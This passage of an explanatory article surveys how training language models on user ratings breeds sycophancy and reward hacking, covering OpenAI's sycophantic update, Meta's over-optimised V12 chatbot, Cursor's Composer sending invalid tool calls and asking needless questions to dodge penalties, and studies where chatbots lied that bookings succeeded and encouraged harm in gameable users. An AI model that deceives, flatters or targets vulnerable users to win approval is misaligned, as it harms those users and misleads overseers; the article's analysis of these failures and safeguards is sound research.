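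The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also brought in fresher data and changed how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The results of OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of its release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who received the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it now calls wrong.

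The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers, and how much people use the product. A model that has learned to please people should do well on the first two, so the test partly measured the same approval the model had been trained to win.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

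OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift toward sycophancy. It has seen user memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence that memory does so broadly. OpenAI's account describes no experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is better evidence that a company's usual tests can miss sycophancy than that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused it.

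### When a higher score made the product worse

Meta had a different kind of failure with its social chatbots. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that Meta evaluated new versions using a reward model, which predicts how engaging people will find a reply. The *win rate* is the share of prompts on which the reward model scores the new version's reply higher than the old one's. On prompts from real users, the twelfth version, V12, had a win rate of 70.7%, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. On prompts from internal testers, its win rate was only 43.7%.

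In a seven-day A/B test, the share of days on which people used the product hardly changed (+0.05%), and activity among those who used it fell by 2.9%. V12 also used far more emojis. Meta concluded that training had pushed the model toward replies whose scores were no longer reliable. It now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning.

Most of V12's reward came from a model of trained annotators' preferences, so its failure shows the danger of optimizing any learned score too far, not just predicted thumbs. Meta still cites the failure, along with the biases described in the previous section, as a reason not to use predicted thumbs as a direct reward.

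Meta instead uses the predictions only to help rank candidate replies, which limits how quickly a fault can spread. If a model writes an odd reply once in 1,000 attempts, that reply will appear among ten candidates only about 1% of the time. Online reinforcement learning can repeat the selection over hundreds of steps, each starting from a slightly changed model, whereas Meta rebuilds its ranked examples once per version and tests the result.

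Correcting the reward doesn't always correct the behaviour. In one experiment, Meta removed all emojis from replies before scoring them, so the reward model couldn't favour them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. According to Meta, the model imitates the style of earlier turns in the conversation, and training can amplify this tendency. A company that found its chatbot too flattering might need to change the conversations it trains on as well as the reward.

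### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Programmers can see the results more clearly than people who are chatting, because they can run the code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor uses users' reactions to train Composer, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' sessions, converts their reactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it for regressions before release. The cycle takes about five hours.

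In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the measure of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delay fell by 10.3%. The company reported these figures itself, without sample sizes or margins of error. Edits that stay in the code are a better sign of quality than a thumbs-up because the user has to keep working with them, but a user can keep a faulty edit without noticing the fault.

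Training on users' reactions also taught Composer two ways to avoid negative rewards. The first involved *tool calls*, the commands an agent sends to other programs, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by sending an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task. This happens because negative rewards make failed attempts with valid calls less probable, while discarding an example leaves the probability of an invalid call unchanged. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

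Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor Tab's reward also favours showing nothing when the user is unlikely to accept a suggestion, but Cursor intended that effect. Composer's incentive to ask never reversed on its own, and the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward.

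Meta's thumbs predictors had the opposite bias and scored clarifying questions too low. Whether a model learns to ask too many or too few questions therefore depends on how a company converts reactions into rewards, even if its users behave the same way.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely to be caught when the users are real. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, but people who are trying to finish their work complain, and their complaints serve as bug reports. This argument is convincing for broken tool calls, which hold up the user's work, but less so for flattery, because a user who enjoys it has no reason to complain.

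### Users who can be won over

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated the users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* because it would be unethical to train a chatbot to harm real people. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training. A second language model rated its replies from the user's point of view. The researchers trained the chatbot on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations, collected new ones and repeated the process.

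The chatbot learned a different way to earn ratings in each of four settings. When a booking tool failed, it told users that their booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. It agreed with users' political views, however extreme. It left out the drawbacks of harmful actions that users were considering. It also encouraged people who wanted to return to drugs or violence.

At first, all the simulated users gave high ratings to such replies. In the therapy-like setting, the researchers then made only some of the users "gameable", meaning that they could give a harmful reply a good rating. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave the others appropriate advice.

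Suppose a gameable user rates a harmful reply +1 and an honest one −1, and everyone else does the reverse. With 2% of users gameable, the average ratings are:

| What the chatbot does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone honest replies | 0.96 |
| Gives everyone harmful replies | −0.96 |
| Gives harmful replies only to gameable users | 1.00 |

Targeting gameable users raises the average rating by only 0.04, which a company could easily overlook. But in a conversation with a gameable user, it raises the rating from −1 to +1. Within those conversations, the incentive is as strong as it would be if every user were gameable.

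Williams and colleagues also had the trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. In this reasoning, the chatbot almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. It had not written out its reasoning during training, so training on ratings alone was enough to distort that reasoning.

The main weakness of these experiments is that the researchers decided how the simulated users would rate replies. In most settings, the highest-rated replies conflicted directly with the chatbot's safety training, and the researchers call one setting unrealistic. The experiments show what a model can learn if some people rate this way, but they don't measure how many people do.

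There is some evidence from real people that ratings can miss harm. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Sabour and colleagues in which advisers based on GPT-4o had a hidden objective. Participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. However, the advisers were following instructions and hadn't learned from ratings to manipulate people.

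### Larger models and mixed groups of users

Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) tested the effect of size more systematically in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three adapted versions of the settings, where half of the simulated users were gameable. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than the rest, and how this gap correlated with model size.

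| Setting | Correlation between model size and the gap |
|---|---|
| Therapy | −0.84 |
| Advice on a harmful action | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

Larger models exploited gameable users less in the therapy setting and more in the other two. The therapy instructions cast the model as a therapist and described the gameable users as vulnerable, whereas in the advice setting the model had to infer who wanted validation from how people wrote. When Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting to resemble therapy in both respects, larger models no longer exploited users more than smaller ones did. Their explanation is that larger models respond better to an explicit reason for caution but are also better at detecting a wish for validation. Five of the 11 models came from one family, so the correlations rest on fewer than 11 independent cases.

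They also trained two models that had never had safety training. In the therapy setting, both exploited gameable users about as much as the smallest chatbots did. Safety training, not size alone, had protected the larger chatbots, probably by making harmful replies rare. Their method compares five replies to the same prompt, so it can reinforce only replies the model writes. Williams and colleagues instead selected the ten best-rated and ten worst-rated of 160 conversations, so even a rare harmful reply could enter training if it earned a high rating.

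A model can only target certain users if it can tell them apart from the rest, and in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when it can't. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give emotional support to simulated users, with each user's final emotional state as the reward. They varied, from 0 to 50%, the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested the models on 1,000 Reddit posts from people asking whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The Reddit community had judged half of these people to be at fault.

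Before this training, the model told 34% of the people at fault that they weren't in the wrong. Training without any validation-seekers left this figure almost unchanged, but each ten-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised it by three or four points. Asking the model to tell them if they were wrong helped people only slightly. Across the runs with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers, the figure rose by 11 points for those who asked and 13 points for those who didn't.

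The models could still distinguish between people who were at fault and people who weren't, but they had a lower threshold for siding with either group. The original model sided with 34% of those at fault and 61% of the others. A model that distinguished between them equally well but sided with 45% of those at fault would side with about 71% of the others.

When Zhang and colleagues told the model each user's goal during training, it was sycophantic mostly toward users who wanted validation, as in the earlier experiments. It took their side at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with other users. A chatbot that remembers its users may be closer to a model that is told their goals, which could be one reason why OpenAI saw memory make sycophancy worse.

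Replacing the emotional reward with a neutral judge's rating didn't solve the problem either. The judge was another model, which rated the whole conversation without being told what the user wanted. When the share of validation-seekers rose from zero to 50%, agreement with people who were at fault and had asked for honesty still rose by 13 points, compared with 17 under the emotional reward. The judge probably inferred users' preferences from their reactions in the conversation.

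The size of the effect varied between runs, and all the training used one family of simulated users. Neither follow-up tested a model with more than 14 billion parameters, so whether much larger models behave the same way is an open question.

### Finding faults and maximising approval

The case for user ratings is that people find failures a company's own tests miss. The A/B test with real users showed that V12's high scores were misleading, and user feedback helped OpenAI recognise the sycophancy within days of the release. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Jackson and colleagues add that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so a model trained only in simulation learns to work with an inaccurate imitation of its users.

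Meta also found in live traffic that its model often replied in English to people who wrote in Hindi, and sometimes got stuck repeating itself. Engineers collected examples of the language fault and trained the model on corrected versions, which reduced failures on a difficult test set from 75% to 1.5%. Other changes reduced the repetition in live traffic by 57.8%.

In these cases, people's reactions helped engineers find a fault, and the engineers decided what the model should do instead. Sycophancy is a risk when the model is trained to maximise the reaction itself. Such training can still work, as it did for Composer and for Suhr and Artzi's card-game agent, whose users could see whether it had carried out their instructions. Someone who asks for advice about a restaurant can't check the response in this way.

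### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | Evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Verified outcomes | Kongsilp's simulated shopping model learned much more from true outcomes than from users' reactions | Advice and conversation rarely have an outcome that a program can check |
| A low weight for ratings | In Meta's experiment with hearts, the lower weight cost less helpfulness | The chatbot still said goodbye too often |
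| Ratings for ranking only | Meta's engagement rose again after V12 | Meta also limited win rates and made other changes |
| Sycophancy tests before release | Tests designed for the purpose detect the problem | Standard tests often miss it |
| Delayed ratings | None of these projects tested them | People may never learn that an answer was bad |

Verified outcomes have the best support, but the reward still has to cover every way of avoiding a bad result, as the broken tool calls showed. A cap on the weight of ratings needs to apply to all signals that depend on approval combined, including a judge that reads users' reactions, because several small weights can add up, as in the restaurant example.

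Sycophancy tests are useful only if they resemble the conversations in which the problem occurs. Williams and colleagues' chatbots often scored about the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as before training, and when 2% of users were gameable, the difference disappeared. Zhang and colleagues' Qwen models scored within about four points of the original models on a standard sycophancy test, while their agreement with people at fault rose by 6 to 25 points. The researchers detected the change by scoring people who were at fault separately and including requests for honesty. A test that measures only warmth can't detect this change, since a warm reply can still tell someone they were wrong.

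People may approve of an answer before its bad effects appear, a problem that Williams and colleagues call myopia. A delayed rating would address this. The restaurant owner might give a different rating after a year. But by then many other things would have affected the restaurant, the company would have replaced the model, and the users whom the model had served worst might have stopped using it. Jackson and colleagues expect that as agents take on longer tasks, users will rate them less often but more clearly, because users will be judging a finished result. Cursor is still adapting its training to this kind of feedback.

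Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations before training, which often reduced the harm. In the booking setting, though, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to discourage people from booking at all, which is harder to detect. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. Zhang and colleagues tried penalising the model for taking users' side, but the effect varied from run to run. They suggest checking how many users in the training pool want validation. They also suggest adding some who reward a model for challenging them, but they didn't test this.
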